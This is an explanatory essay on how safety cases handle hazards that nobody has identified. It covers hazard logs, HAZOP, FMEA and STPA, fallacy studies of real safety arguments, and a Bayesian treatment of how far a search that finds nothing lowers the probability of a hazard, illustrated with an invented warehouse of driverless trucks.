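# Treating unidentified hazards as absent in safety arguments

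## Hazards, hazard logs and safety cases

Treating unidentified hazards as absent is an error in safety arguments. Engineers who want to show that an aircraft, a chemical plant or a piece of software is safe usually list the ways it could hurt someone, show that each is under control, and conclude that the system is safe. That conclusion also depends on the list containing every hazard that matters, an assumption they often leave unstated.

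Safety engineers call the items on the list hazards, the list itself a hazard log, and the argument based on it a safety case, but they do not all use these terms in the same way. In an invented example, a company runs a warehouse where driverless trucks carry pallets between the loading dock and the storage aisles, across floors where people also walk. Each truck has a battery, brakes, a laser scanner that detects obstacles, and a wireless link to a central traffic computer, which assigns routes and decides which truck goes first at a crossing. Before the trucks start work, the company's engineers write down twenty hazards.

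### Accident, hazard, cause, risk and control

An accident is an event that causes a loss people want to avoid, but which losses count is a choice. *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* (2010), a manual for airports and air traffic services from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, counts deaths, serious injuries and the loss of or heavy damage to an aircraft. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a survey of methods for nuclear control equipment, uses a broader definition that includes pollution, property damage and a failed mission. On that definition, a factory robot that fails to move its item has had an accident. The choice determines from the start what the engineers will look for. If the warehouse company counts only injuries, nobody will log a truck that drops its pallets in an empty aisle.

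A hazard is a state of a system that, together with conditions around it, can lead to harm. Teikari uses the word in nearly this sense. The Civil Aviation Authority uses it more loosely, for any condition, event or circumstance that could induce an accident. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on safety cases for AI systems, also defines it loosely, following an international standard, as a potential source of harm. Under the looser definitions, the truck's battery and weight are both hazards. Under the stricter one, the hazard is a truck moving towards a person too fast to stop in time. The stricter definition is more useful to a designer, who can control the truck's speed but not where people walk.

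A cause is whatever brings the system into the hazardous state. Dust on the scanner window could do it, and so could worn brakes or a speed limit set for dry floors. A hazard usually has several causes, and a cause need not be a breakdown.

Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Analysts commonly use a grid that classes each combination as acceptable, unacceptable or in need of review. In the Civil Aviation Authority's sample grid, a hazard that leads to a major incident, such as a near collision between aircraft, less than once in ten million hours is acceptable. Fifty hazards that each lead to the same incident once in a hundred million hours would each be acceptable alone, but together they would cause it about once in two million hours, which needs review. The regulator therefore tells analysts to add up the likelihoods of all hazards that share an outcome,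 but this total leaves out any hazard that nobody recorded.

A control is a measure that makes a hazard less likely or its harm less severe. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers first try to remove the hazard, and reduce the risk if they cannot. The Civil Aviation Authority's options include redesign, new procedures, staffing and training, and giving up the operation. The regulator also tells engineers to check whether a control creates new hazards.

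### Three ways to search

Hazard identification is the organised search for a system's hazards before they cause harm. Analysts draw on records of past accidents, hold brainstorming sessions and work through the design with a systematic method. Three such methods are in common use, each with a different starting point.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, came from the chemical industry. In the Civil Aviation Authority's version, a team of five to seven people, under a leader from outside the project, goes through a diagram of the design part by part. At each part the leader applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late", to some property of that part, and the team works out what each resulting deviation would lead to. "More" applied to the load gives a truck carrying too heavy a pallet. "Reverse" applied to travel gives a truck that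 backs up when it should go forward, and "no" applied to the wireless signal gives one that has lost contact with the traffic computer. The team records the causes and consequences of every credible deviation, and which deviations it judged not credible. It must not drop a hazard because protection already exists. The study ends when the team has applied every guideword to every part, so the hazards it can find depend on the diagram and the guidewords.

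FMEA, failure mode and effects analysis, starts from the components. For each one, analysts consider how it could fail: it might operate too soon, fail to operate, fail to stop, break down during operation or work with errors. Each failure mode gets a row in a worksheet, with its cause, its effects on the next component and the whole system, the means of detecting it and any existing safeguards. FMECA, a variant, adds a rating of how critical each failure is. For the truck's scanner, one row might describe how dust on the window leads the scanner to report a clear path, so that the truck drives on towards a person. The method suits hardware because engineers know from experience how hardware fails. Teikari notes that the failure modes of software components are generally unknown.

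System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest of the three and starts from commands. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, built it on the observation that accidents can happen when no component has failed. In their account of the Mars Polar Lander, the sensors on the landing legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded, and the software registered a touchdown. It then shut down the descent engines, as it was designed to do on landing, while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. The sensor noise was expected, but nobody had put it into the software requirements.

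Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, a set of teaching slides, divides the method into four steps. The analysts name the losses and hazards that concern them; they draw the control structure, meaning who or what gives commands to whom; they look for unsafe commands; and they work out scenarios in which those commands could occur. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not give it when safety requires it;
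- the controller gives it when it creates a hazard;
- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Whether a command is unsafe depends on the situation, so analysts list the situations too. In an example that Teikari reproduces, opening a train's doors is hazardous while the train is moving or has stopped out of line with the platform, but not when an alarm has gone off and the train is standing still. For the warehouse, the analysts would find that the traffic computer's "start" command is unsafe if it comes while a worker is still loading the truck. They would then look for reasons why the computer might send it at that point. For example, the computer might treat loading as finished once the pallet reaches its expected weight, while the worker is still strapping the load down. In that case, every part would be doing what its designers specified.

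How much each method finds in practice is a question for measurement, and the methods' own promoters are not the best judges of it.

### The hazard log and the safety case

The engineers record the hazards they identify in a hazard log, which they keep up to date with each hazard's assessment, controls and status. The Civil Aviation Authority's model is a set of forms, one for each hazard or for each of its consequences, with fields for who found the hazard, what it could lead to, how likely and how severe that is, who must act on it, by when, and whether the entry is still open. Entries can also come from staff who notice something while working. Three of the twenty entries in the log for the trucks are shown below in shortened form.

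| Entry | Hazard | Cause | Possible harm | Assessment | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Truck moves towards a person too fast to stop in time | Dust on the scanner window | Crushing injury or death | Very severe, very unlikely with the control in place | Scanner tests its own window; truck halts if the view is blocked | Closed |
| 12 | Truck travels without contact with the traffic computer | Loss of the wireless signal | Collision at a crossing | Severe, unlikely with the control in place | Truck brakes to a halt after one second without a signal | Closed |
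| 17 | Truck starts while a worker is loading it | "Start" command comes too early | Fall or crushing injury | (blank) | (blank) | Open |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, and industries from aerospace to healthcare have since followed. Evidence such as brake test results becomes part of a safety case only when somebody states the claim it supports and explains why it supports that claim.

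For the warehouse, the top claim would be that the trucks are acceptably safe to carry pallets in this building, at this speed, among trained staff. Each hazard in the log would have its own claim below that, with the relevant tests, calculations and inspection records beneath it. Feakins and colleagues structure an argument for an advanced AI system the same way. Their top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and under it they place two hazardous events as illustrations.

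The organisation that will run the system normally writes the case, with technical evidence from its suppliers. In British aviation that means the airport or the air traffic service provider. The Civil Aviation Authority may audit the case and must sometimes give approval before the system goes into service, but the provider remains responsible for the quality of the analysis. The case is used to decide whether to put a system into service or change one that is already running. Someone must also accept the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and Feakins and colleagues call this person the risk owner or duty holder. For the trucks, the company's safety engineers would write the case with the manufacturer's test data, an assessor from outside the project would review it, and the site director would decide whether the trucks may start.

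Both documents should change with the system. The Civil Aviation Authority expects operators to review a safety case periodically, because the conditions it was based on may no longer hold. The Authority gives the example of an airport where traffic has grown. If the company moved the trucks into a cold store with ice on the floor, the old case would not cover them.

### Four situations a hazard can be in

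On the day the director has to decide, a hazard of the trucks can be in one of four situations.

An identified hazard can be listed and controlled. Entries 4 and 12 each have a cause, an assessment and a control, and the engineers have closed them. The harm could still happen. For example, the scanner's self-test may miss a thin film of grease, and the director accepts that remaining risk by approving the trucks. But the reasoning is written down, so the assessor can challenge it.

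A hazard can be listed in the log but never assessed. Entry 17, for example, has only a description. It still counts towards the total of twenty, so an engineer could truthfully write in a summary that the team has "identified twenty hazards and recorded them in the log". Someone who read only the summary would not know that nobody has done anything about one of them. An assessor who opens the log will see the blank fields. The Civil Aviation Authority recommends reviewing the log at milestones, such as just before a system enters service, to make sure that someone has dealt with each hazard or accepted its risk.

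A hazard can be missing from the log because it was known but excluded. The company's engineers know that a battery can catch fire while it charges, but they left this out because the scope statement, the paragraph that says what the analysis covers, starts when a truck leaves the charging bay and ends when it returns. An excluded hazard is one that somebody responsible for the analysis knows about and keeps out of it by a scope statement, boundary, cut-off or assumption. The exclusion may be reasonable if the building's fire plan deals with battery fires, but whoever wrote that plan may have assumed that the truck project had dealt with them. The Civil Aviation Authority points out that a search can find only hazards that fall within the system description, and asks for boundaries wide enough to include every possible impact of the system. The STPA handbook, in a passage that the open-source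 software foundation Eclipse reproduces in its documentation, advises analysts to write down any losses they have explicitly excluded, which also allows a reviewer to question those exclusions.

Finally, a hazard may be unidentified. Suppose that the warehouse's fire alarm cuts the power to the wireless network. Every truck then loses its signal and brakes to a halt within a second, and some block the aisles through which people have to escape. No part has failed, and the control in entry 12 has worked as its designers intended, but it has produced a hazard that is not in the log. In a real warehouse, the analysts would not know of this hazard until an incident or a better search revealed it. A cleaner on the night shift may have seen the trucks block an aisle during an alarm test, but for the purposes of the safety case the hazard remains unidentified until someone responsible for the analysis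 records it.

From the log alone, the director can learn something about the dusty scanner, the lost signal and the early start. There is a trace of the battery fire in the scope statement but not in the log, and no trace of the blocked escape route in any document. An argument that rests only on the log therefore gives the director no information about either hazard, because the log's twenty entries would be the same if the batteries could not burn and the alarm ran on a separate circuit.

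## The step from identified hazards to a safe system

An argument from a hazard log to a safe system has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every hazard in the log has an adequate control.
2. The log contains every hazard that matters to the safety decision.
3. Therefore, the system is acceptably safe.

The argument needs item 2, the completeness premise, because item 1 covers only the hazards in the log. If the log contains every hazard that matters, the engineers can conclude that each of those hazards has an adequate control. If it omits one, such as the blocked escape route in the warehouse, they can conclude nothing about that hazard. To reach item 3, they must also show that the remaining risks are acceptable when added together.

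The two premises need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can support item 1 entry by entry, with a test or a calculation for each control. The completeness premise is that no hazard that matters is missing from the log, which tests of the logged controls cannot establish. The warehouse company could double its budget for testing brakes and scanners without learning anything about the fire alarm. A safety case can therefore contain hundreds of pages of evidence for item 1 and none for completeness.

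### How the completeness premise disappears

Safety arguments sometimes leave the step from identified hazards to a safe system unstated. *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, a set of slides by Cassano and Maibaum on the logic of safety arguments, gives this example: "All identified system hazards have been mitigated. Therefore, the system is safe." Next to it is another: "Pigs can fly. Therefore, the system is safe." The first sounds better, but neither includes a rule connecting its premise to its conclusion. To supply one, Cassano and Maibaum use the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided everyday arguments into evidence, a claim, a warrant that links the two, backing for the warrant, and the circumstances in which the claim would fail. For the trucks, the evidence would be the controls on the logged hazards, and the warrant would be that a system with controls on all its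 logged hazards is safe. The claim would fail if a hazard were missing from the log, and anyone who fills in Toulmin's pattern has to write that exception down.

Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, set out ten patterns of reasoning common in safety cases. In their "argument from hazard avoidance", the single premise is that the engineers have addressed all identified hazards, and the conclusion is that the system is acceptably safe. The completeness of the hazard list comes up only in the critical questions that a reviewer can ask about the argument. In their worked example, an insulin pump has eight identified hazards, and the argument has one premise for each and none for completeness. Another of their patterns is to argue that a system is safe because each of its functions is safe. There, they make the absence of hazardous interactions between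 functions a premise, so the writer has to support it whether or not a reviewer asks. Yuan and Kelly could have made the completeness of the hazard list a premise too.

Other writers state the premise without supporting it. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, begins with a sample diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments as claims that branch downwards until they end in evidence. Each hazard has its own claim, and an oval to one side states the assumption that all hazards are completely and correctly identified. The notation requires evidence for claims but not for assumptions, so the diagram is complete under its rules. The diagram is a simplified illustration, which they go on to improve.

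A definition can also hide the premise. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example of an insulin pump, and defines "adequately safe" to mean that the risk from all hazards is as low as reasonably practicable. It then argues over the "identified credible hazards", which it defines as the hazards in the log. The change from all hazards to logged hazards happens in a note explaining a term, where few readers would look for a premise. Hawkins then challenges his own argument on this point because his method requires it, but a writer without such a method could easily stop at the definition.

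If a reviewer does ask whether the log is complete, Yuan and Kelly recommend that the engineers reply with evidence about process by pointing to their experience and to standard techniques such as HAZOP. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues suggest a similar remedy but judge the argument more strictly. They say that arguing that the hazards have been mitigated, without showing that the team identified all of them, confuses necessary and sufficient conditions. They advise the writer to include the identification process in the argument.

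The warehouse company could truthfully write that six qualified people held a two-day HAZOP under an outside leader and followed the published standard. Concluding that the log is complete takes two more inferences. The first is that a team that followed a standard process did the work properly. Yuan and Kelly have a separate pattern for this inference, with questions about whether the process suits the situation, whether the people had enough experience, and whether time or money was short. The second is that a team that did the work properly found every hazard. Good answers to those questions do not establish this, because a careful team working from a diagram without the fire alarm will not discover what the alarm does to the wireless network.

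Yuan and Kelly are more cautious about process evidence when the subject is software. They note that a team can follow every prescribed step and still produce software that contributes to a hazard, so they treat a standard process as support for other evidence and not as direct evidence of quality. The same caution seems right for a hazard log, which is also the product of skilled work. Process evidence has some value, since a competent team should find more hazards than a careless one. Its value depends on what share of hazards such teams usually find, and a record that the workshop took place does not include that figure.

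### Two reviewers and three safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, investigated how often real safety cases contain faulty reasoning. They suspected from their earlier studies of accidents that it was common. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and picked three that were organised clearly enough for people without expertise in the field to analyse.

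One safety case argued for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace so that more could fly at once. The reviewers read only its nine pages of diagrams. Another, 22 pages of bulleted text, argued that a radioactive waste store was feasible in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, and that the clay was stable enough for the store to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. The last was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all of European airspace, with two pages of diagrams.

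Two of the four researchers read all three cases independently. Each highlighted any passage that seemed to contain faulty reasoning and noted why. They then compared notes and agreed on which passages were fallacious.

| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Marked by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
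| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Across the three cases the reviewers agreed on 45 fallacies, and only eight of those were in both sets of notes. Greenwell and colleagues do not give this overlap, but it follows from the other columns.

Part of the gap between the two reviewers comes from how they worked. In the case on vertical separation, the same weak inference appeared repeatedly. Reviewer A marked it a few times and then ignored it, while reviewer B marked every instance. But leaving out that inference's category does not bring their results closer, because none of the 13 fallacies in the other categories appeared in both sets of notes. For example, each reviewer marked two passages for misleading language, and all four passages were different. Reviewer A found more kinds of fallacy, which Greenwell and colleagues suggest may be due to a stronger background in logic.

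The study examined only three safety cases, chosen partly because they were easy to read, and two of them were preliminary. The reviewers were testing their own hypothesis, and nobody outside the team checked their judgements. The counts are therefore weak evidence about how many fallacies a typical safety case contains. The lack of overlap between the reviewers' findings is more informative. Both knew what they were looking for and read the same nine pages of diagrams, yet each missed at least eleven flaws that the other found, so a third reader would probably have found more.

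One recurring fault in the vertical separation case resembles the use of process evidence to argue for completeness. The case lists four reasons as direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one concerns validity. The other three state that the project had specified various aspects of the training. In the whole-airspace case, the reviewers found a gap closer to a missing hazard. Neither of its two arguments considered interactions between regions, such as one controller handing an aircraft over to the next. This omission accounts for two of the eight fallacies that both reviewers found.

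### The taxonomy and its entry on ignorance

To help engineers find such faults, Greenwell and colleagues drew up a list of fallacies. They started from five general catalogues, the longest of which had 107 entries. They merged near-duplicates and removed emotional appeals, deliberate deceptions, errors in formal logic, and others they thought unlikely in a safety case, such as wishful thinking, which nobody would write openly into a safety argument. This left 33 fallacies in eight groups: circular reasoning, diversionary arguments, fallacious appeals, mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omission of key evidence, and linguistic fallacies. They had first tried three groups from a logic textbook, but a reviewer had to know already what was wrong with an argument to use them. The eight groups mostly follow the kinds of argument a reviewer meets.

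"Arguing from Ignorance" is one of the unsupported assertions. A writer commits it by supporting a claim only with a lack of evidence that the claim is false. In the entry's invented example, a writer asserts that the team has identified all credible hazards and adds that there is no evidence of any others. Greenwell and colleagues object that the writer does not mention any effort to look for such evidence.

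They also accept the argument as non-fallacious if its writer cites a "sufficiently-exhaustive search for counter-evidence" that found none. The argument then depends on the quality of the search rather than its own wording, but they do not say how exhaustive the search has to be. The warehouse engineers could write "we found no other hazards" after an hour's discussion or after a month of trials that included a fire drill, and the statement would be stronger evidence after the trials. How far a failed search should lower the probability of a hazard depends on how likely the search was to find the hazard if it existed.

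### Why the reviewers cleared the Opalinus Clay case

The exception mattered in the Opalinus Clay case, which both reviewers considered the most convincing. Reviewer A marked one passage in it as arguing from ignorance, but the two later agreed that its reasoning was sound. Greenwell and colleagues do not identify the passage or explain the change of mind, but they quote two passages that are plausible candidates.

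One is a line in the list of arguments for safety: "No issues have been identified that have the potential to compromise safety." By itself, this line has the same form as the invented example in the taxonomy. But the case also included arguments that the store would comply with the regulations, that any radioactive material it released would be well below natural levels, and that it would perform better in reality than in the calculations. A panel of experts had also searched for problems by developing and considering scenarios in which the store might behave differently than expected. If this was the passage, the reviewers presumably judged that the search was good enough, or that the line added only a little to a case that was strong enough without it.

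The other candidate is an assumption about people who might one day dig into the store. The writers considered only what people could do with present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues comment that an unforeseen invention could make the analysis moot, but that it is hard to imagine how anyone could avoid such an assumption. This explanation fits the number of criticisms, since Reviewer A marked three fallacies in the case, two of them omissions of key evidence, and the paper discusses three criticisms, of which the other two are plainly about omitted evidence. If this was the passage, the difference was that the writers had stated the assumption openly, so readers could see the limits of the claim. A good search could not have made the difference, because nobody can search the technology of the distant future.

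On either reading, the reviewers had to look beyond the sentence. The expert panel had chosen which scenarios to analyse, and the reviewers also criticised the safety case for not listing the scenarios the panel had rejected or giving its reasons. The verdict of sound reasoning may well be right, but a reader could not have confirmed from the safety case alone that the search was thorough.

Software would have the same trouble. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues translate safety arguments into formal logic so that software can detect fallacies, and describe how it could recognise six kinds. They leave arguing from ignorance for later work. Software can check whether a diagram includes a search, but not whether the search was any good.

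### A separate argument for confidence

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose making the completeness premise visible again by dividing a safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system and its parts. In the confidence argument, the writers give reasons for believing the safety argument and record what they do not know. Hawkins and colleagues call any gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence an assurance deficit. In their diagram, a small black rectangle marks each place where the safety argument needs support from the confidence argument. One rectangle is on the link to the hazard list, so the writers have to defend what was a bare assumption in the first diagram.

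At each marked place, the writers must do the following:

- give grounds for believing the assertion;
- identify the gaps in knowledge that remain;
- show that each remaining gap is acceptable, either because evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist or because the safety argument would survive if it did.

If developers cannot show that a gap is acceptable, they can change the design, restrict how people use the system, find independent evidence for the safety argument or strengthen the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues accept that some gaps will always remain, and match the effort spent on each gap to its risk.

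The writers of a safety argument can normally justify a possible gap in the hazard list only by showing that a missing hazard is unlikely. Hawkins and colleagues note that leaving out a hazard might invalidate the safety claim, so the writers cannot rely on the argument surviving the omission. The claim that a missing hazard is unlikely is a weaker form of the completeness premise, one that evidence from a search can support. However, the writers must also claim to have identified the gaps in their own knowledge, and their list of those gaps can have omissions too.

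Their worked example, an insulin pump with five hazards, does not settle how to do this for hazards. They mark the completeness of the hazard list as one of the places that need support, but the one they develop is whether the design document matches the pump. They consider the doubt that patients may alter their pumps, and reply that there are no reports of tampering and that the pump's own checks would very probably reveal it. The lack of reports counts for little unless somebody would have noticed and reported a case. The second reply provides most of the support, because it gives a reason to expect a signal if tampering had occurred.

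Engineers can object that a confidence argument may become one more unsupported assertion, and Hawkins's later pump example illustrates the danger. His hazard log initially lists blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. He then raises a general challenge, that the process of identifying hazards may have been insufficient, and a specific one, that the log omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which patients have had with earlier pumps. He adds allergic reactions to the log. He answers the general challenge with a confidence argument, in which he claims sufficient confidence that the log is complete because the process was rigorous and clearly defined, qualified people followed it, and others reviewed the result.

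But the same process had just missed a hazard known from earlier pumps, and the confidence argument does not account for this. The corrected log is also shorter than the lists in the two other pump examples.

| Hazard | Hawkins and colleagues | Yuan and Kelly | Hawkins, corrected log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much insulin, or blood sugar too low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Too little insulin, or blood sugar too high | Yes | Yes | Yes |
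| Infection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allergic reaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electric shock | Yes | No | No |
| Interference with other medical equipment | No | Yes | No |
| Parts breaking off in the body | No | Yes | No |
| Power failure | No | Yes | No |
| Poor contact of sensor or actuator | No | Yes | No |

All three lists are teaching examples, and none is presented as the result of a real analysis. Some of the differences are a matter of wording, since a flat battery or a loose sensor could count as a cause of a wrong dose. Electric shock, interference and broken parts are harder to explain this way, and Hawkins had included electric shock in the earlier example he wrote with Kelly and others. The statements about a rigorous process and qualified people would fit all three lists equally well.

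Hawkins adds a second kind of support, which can show that the log is incomplete. Once the pumps are in use, patients and staff must have a way to report new hazards, know about it and have the tools to use it. Evidence of this sort exposed the allergic reaction. But these reports arrive after the pump is approved, and the first may be of an injury.

### Missing hazards in a recent list of defeaters

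Researchers now often use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case or the step that leads to it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched publications from 2004 to 2024 and added their own arguments about small drones. This gave them six safety arguments with recorded defeaters, and they sorted the defeaters into seven categories: logical fallacies, context, validity of evidence, requirements, structure, adversaries and uncertainty.

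A hazard missing from the log has no category of its own. The two nearest categories are the missing requirement and what Gohar and colleagues call an ontological defeater, a risk that nobody has yet identified or anticipated. For the trucks, a missing requirement could be a rule that they must keep escape routes clear during a fire alarm, but a reviewer would notice that the rule was absent only after thinking of the alarm. Gohar and colleagues' example of an ontological defeater is an unforeseen phenomenon that makes a drone misidentify obstacles. The objection that such a risk may exist applies to every safety case, so a reviewer who raises it gives the engineers nothing specific to check.

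Gohar and colleagues also retain argument from ignorance as a logical fallacy. Their example is someone who concludes that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Their definition omits the exception for a sufficiently exhaustive search. Under that definition, passing a demanding test every day for a year would support the claim that a battery is healthy no better than no testing at all.

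They offer the taxonomy as a checklist for developers and reviewers, but warn that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of new defeaters. This risk applies to hazard lists, because a reviewer could work through all seven categories without being prompted to look for hazards missing from the log.

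## When finding nothing counts as evidence

Greenwell and colleagues leave open how exhaustive a search must be before "we found no other hazards" is a sound argument that no others exist. Philosophers and psychologists have studied the same kind of reasoning outside engineering, and their work leads to a formula for how much a search that found nothing should lower the probability of a hazard.

### When reasoning from a lack of evidence is sound

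Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) distinguishes cases where this reasoning is sound from cases where it is a fallacy. In its basic pattern, a claim is judged false because people would know if it were true, and nobody does. In the warehouse example, the engineers know of no way the trucks could block an escape route, and they would conclude that there is none because they would know if there were. The argument fails because the trucks could block a route without the engineers knowing it was possible.

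Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, objects that Walton's first premise leaves open who would know and why. He replaces it with the premise that, if the claim were true, we could reasonably expect to have reliable evidence of it. A reviewer can then ask whether the evidence is missing and whether it was reasonable to expect any. Hinton thinks the second question will usually decide the matter, and he leaves the parties to argue it in each case.

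*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses probability theory to examine the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. It argues that the motto is false when the person is not already certain of the answer, the evidence is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false, and the person takes account of everything else they know. Under those conditions, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear came. Somebody who never looked outside would see no tracks in either case, so the argument requires a search. It also fails if a friend in the cabin covers up every track. Similarly, if warehouse supervisors discourage staff from reporting near misses, the incident book may be empty even if the trucks are dangerous.

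Stephens points out that his argument shows only which way belief should move, not how far. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who studied the motto in connection with gaps in the fossil record, measures how far by comparing how probable the observation is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reach a similar view from psychology, treating the textbook examples of the fallacy as weak arguments rather than unsound ones. "Nobody has proved that ghosts do not exist" and "nobody has found any side effects of this drug" have much the same form, but the second is stronger evidence because drug trials would probably reveal side effects if there were any.

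Ordinary readers seem to judge arguments partly in this way. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, and asked how convinced the listener should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments citing a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, and those citing a poor one, such as interviews with passers-by, averaged 3.21. The difference between arguments for the proposition (4.53) and against it (4.27) was much smaller. These ratings measure what people find convincing, which may differ from what should convince them.

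### The probability that a hazard remains

Hahn and colleagues calculate the strength of a negative finding with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. For a particular hazard, the calculation needs the probability before the search that the hazard exists, p, and the detection probability, d. The detection probability is the chance that the search would have found the hazard if it existed.

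A search can find nothing in two ways:

- the hazard exists and the search misses it, with probability p(1 − d);
- the hazard does not exist, with probability 1 − p.

These add up to 1 − pd. The probability that the hazard exists, after a search that found nothing, is the share of this total that comes from the first case:

**p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

The formula assumes that a search never reports a hazard that does not exist. Real teams do raise false alarms, but these go into the log, where somebody can check them.

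Suppose that p is 0.3, so 30 of every 100 similar warehouses have the hazard. A search with a detection probability of 0.8 finds it in 24 of them and misses it in 6. The search finds nothing in 76 warehouses, and 6 of those, or about 8%, have the hazard. If the detection probability is only 0.2, the search finds the hazard in 6 warehouses and misses it in 24. It finds nothing in 94 warehouses, and 24 of those, or about 26%, have the hazard. In both cases, a team could truthfully write in its safety case that it searched and found nothing, but that result cuts the probability of the hazard by almost three quarters in the first case and barely changes it in the second.

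Let d be the probability that a search finds the hazard if it exists. Finding nothing then has probability 1 − d if the hazard exists and 1 if it does not, so a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds of the hazard by 1 − d. This divides the odds by ten when d = 0.9 but leaves them unchanged when d = 0, no matter how many people searched or for how long.

The probability of detecting a hazard depends on both the hazard and the search method. An analysis of component failures might have a 90% chance of finding that dust can blind the scanner, but almost no chance of finding that the fire alarm cuts the wireless network, because the network would be working as designed. A fire drill with the trucks running would very probably reveal the blocked escape route but nothing about the scanner. A safety case that gives one figure for the thoroughness of its hazard identification averages over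 hazards that the method finds easily and hazards that it cannot find.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, disputes that a lack of evidence matters only when people had good reason to expect some. He observes that geologists who study the distant past rarely expect to find evidence, yet treat its absence as evidence anyway. He defends the practice because it gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. That is a good reason for engineers to follow up an unexpected gap in their findings, but it doesn't justify approving the trucks, because the site director needs to know how probable the hazard is now.

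### Searching again with the same checklist

If two searches are independent, their effects on the odds multiply. With d = 0.8, each search that finds nothing would divide the odds of the hazard by five, so two would lower its probability from 30% to 8% and then to under 2%. Safety cases often contain several rounds of hazard identification, and a reader may be tempted to combine them this way.

Searches by similar people using the same method are not independent, because a hazard that the first team missed is likely to be one that the method does not cover. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that a hazard exists, and a 50% chance that the team's checklist covers it if it does. A team using the checklist finds a covered hazard 80% of the time and never finds one outside it. The first search therefore has a 40% chance of finding the hazard if it exists. The table gives the probability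 that the hazard exists after repeated searches that found nothing.

| Searches that found nothing | If the searches were independent | With the same checklist each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 13% | 18% |
| 3 | 8% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 18% |

The second search with the checklist lowers the probability by about two percentage points, entirely because it could have caught covered hazards that the first team overlooked. Repeating the search provides no evidence about hazards outside the checklist, because it can't detect them. A second search provides more evidence if it starts from something other than the checklist, such as a fire drill or interviews with the night shift.

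Dependence can also mislead a team that does find something. In a system with twenty hazards, a search might have a 90% chance of finding each of ten and a 10% chance of finding each of the others. The first search will find about ten hazards, nine easy and one hard. An equally good second search will find about two of the remaining ten, since nearly all of them are hard. About eight hazards are then still unidentified, but the team may take the drop from ten to two as a sign that the list is almost complete. Capture-recapture, which estimates what two teams have both missed by comparing their findings, has the same problem.

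### One named hazard and every other hazard

The formula applies to one hazard that somebody has described. Engineers who suspect that the trucks may block an escape route can search for that hazard by holding a fire drill at the busiest hour, and can argue about how likely the drill was to reveal it. A good search can therefore support the claim that this particular hazard is absent.

"No further hazard exists" is much harder to support, partly because it covers many possible hazards at once. Suppose there are fifty possible hazards that the engineers have not recorded, and their searches have reduced the probability of each to 2%. If the fifty are independent, the chance that none of them exists is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the warehouse is more likely than not to have at least one.

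The engineers also have no description of the hazards they claim to have ruled out, so they cannot design a search for them or say how likely a search was to reveal them. They can at most estimate an average detection probability from hazards found in other systems. Those hazards were all possible to find, so the average is likely to be too high for any that remain unidentified.

In an example from Hahn and colleagues, the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith has not said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied yet, this is no evidence that he is coming, but if everyone has replied, he almost certainly is. Between these extremes, confidence should grow with the number of replies. The organiser can check the replies against a staff list, but engineers have no complete list of hazards to check their log against.

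### Accident-free operation as a search

An hour of operation is also a search for hazards, but it may reveal one by hurting somebody. If a hazard exists, the small chance that it causes an accident in a given hour is that hour's detection probability. Operators who argue that a system is safe because it has run for years without an accident are relying on many such searches.

The rule of three gives the strength of this evidence. If an accident has the same chance r in every hour, independently of other hours, the chance of n hours without an accident is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that fits a clean record reasonably well. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians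 therefore say they are 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n.

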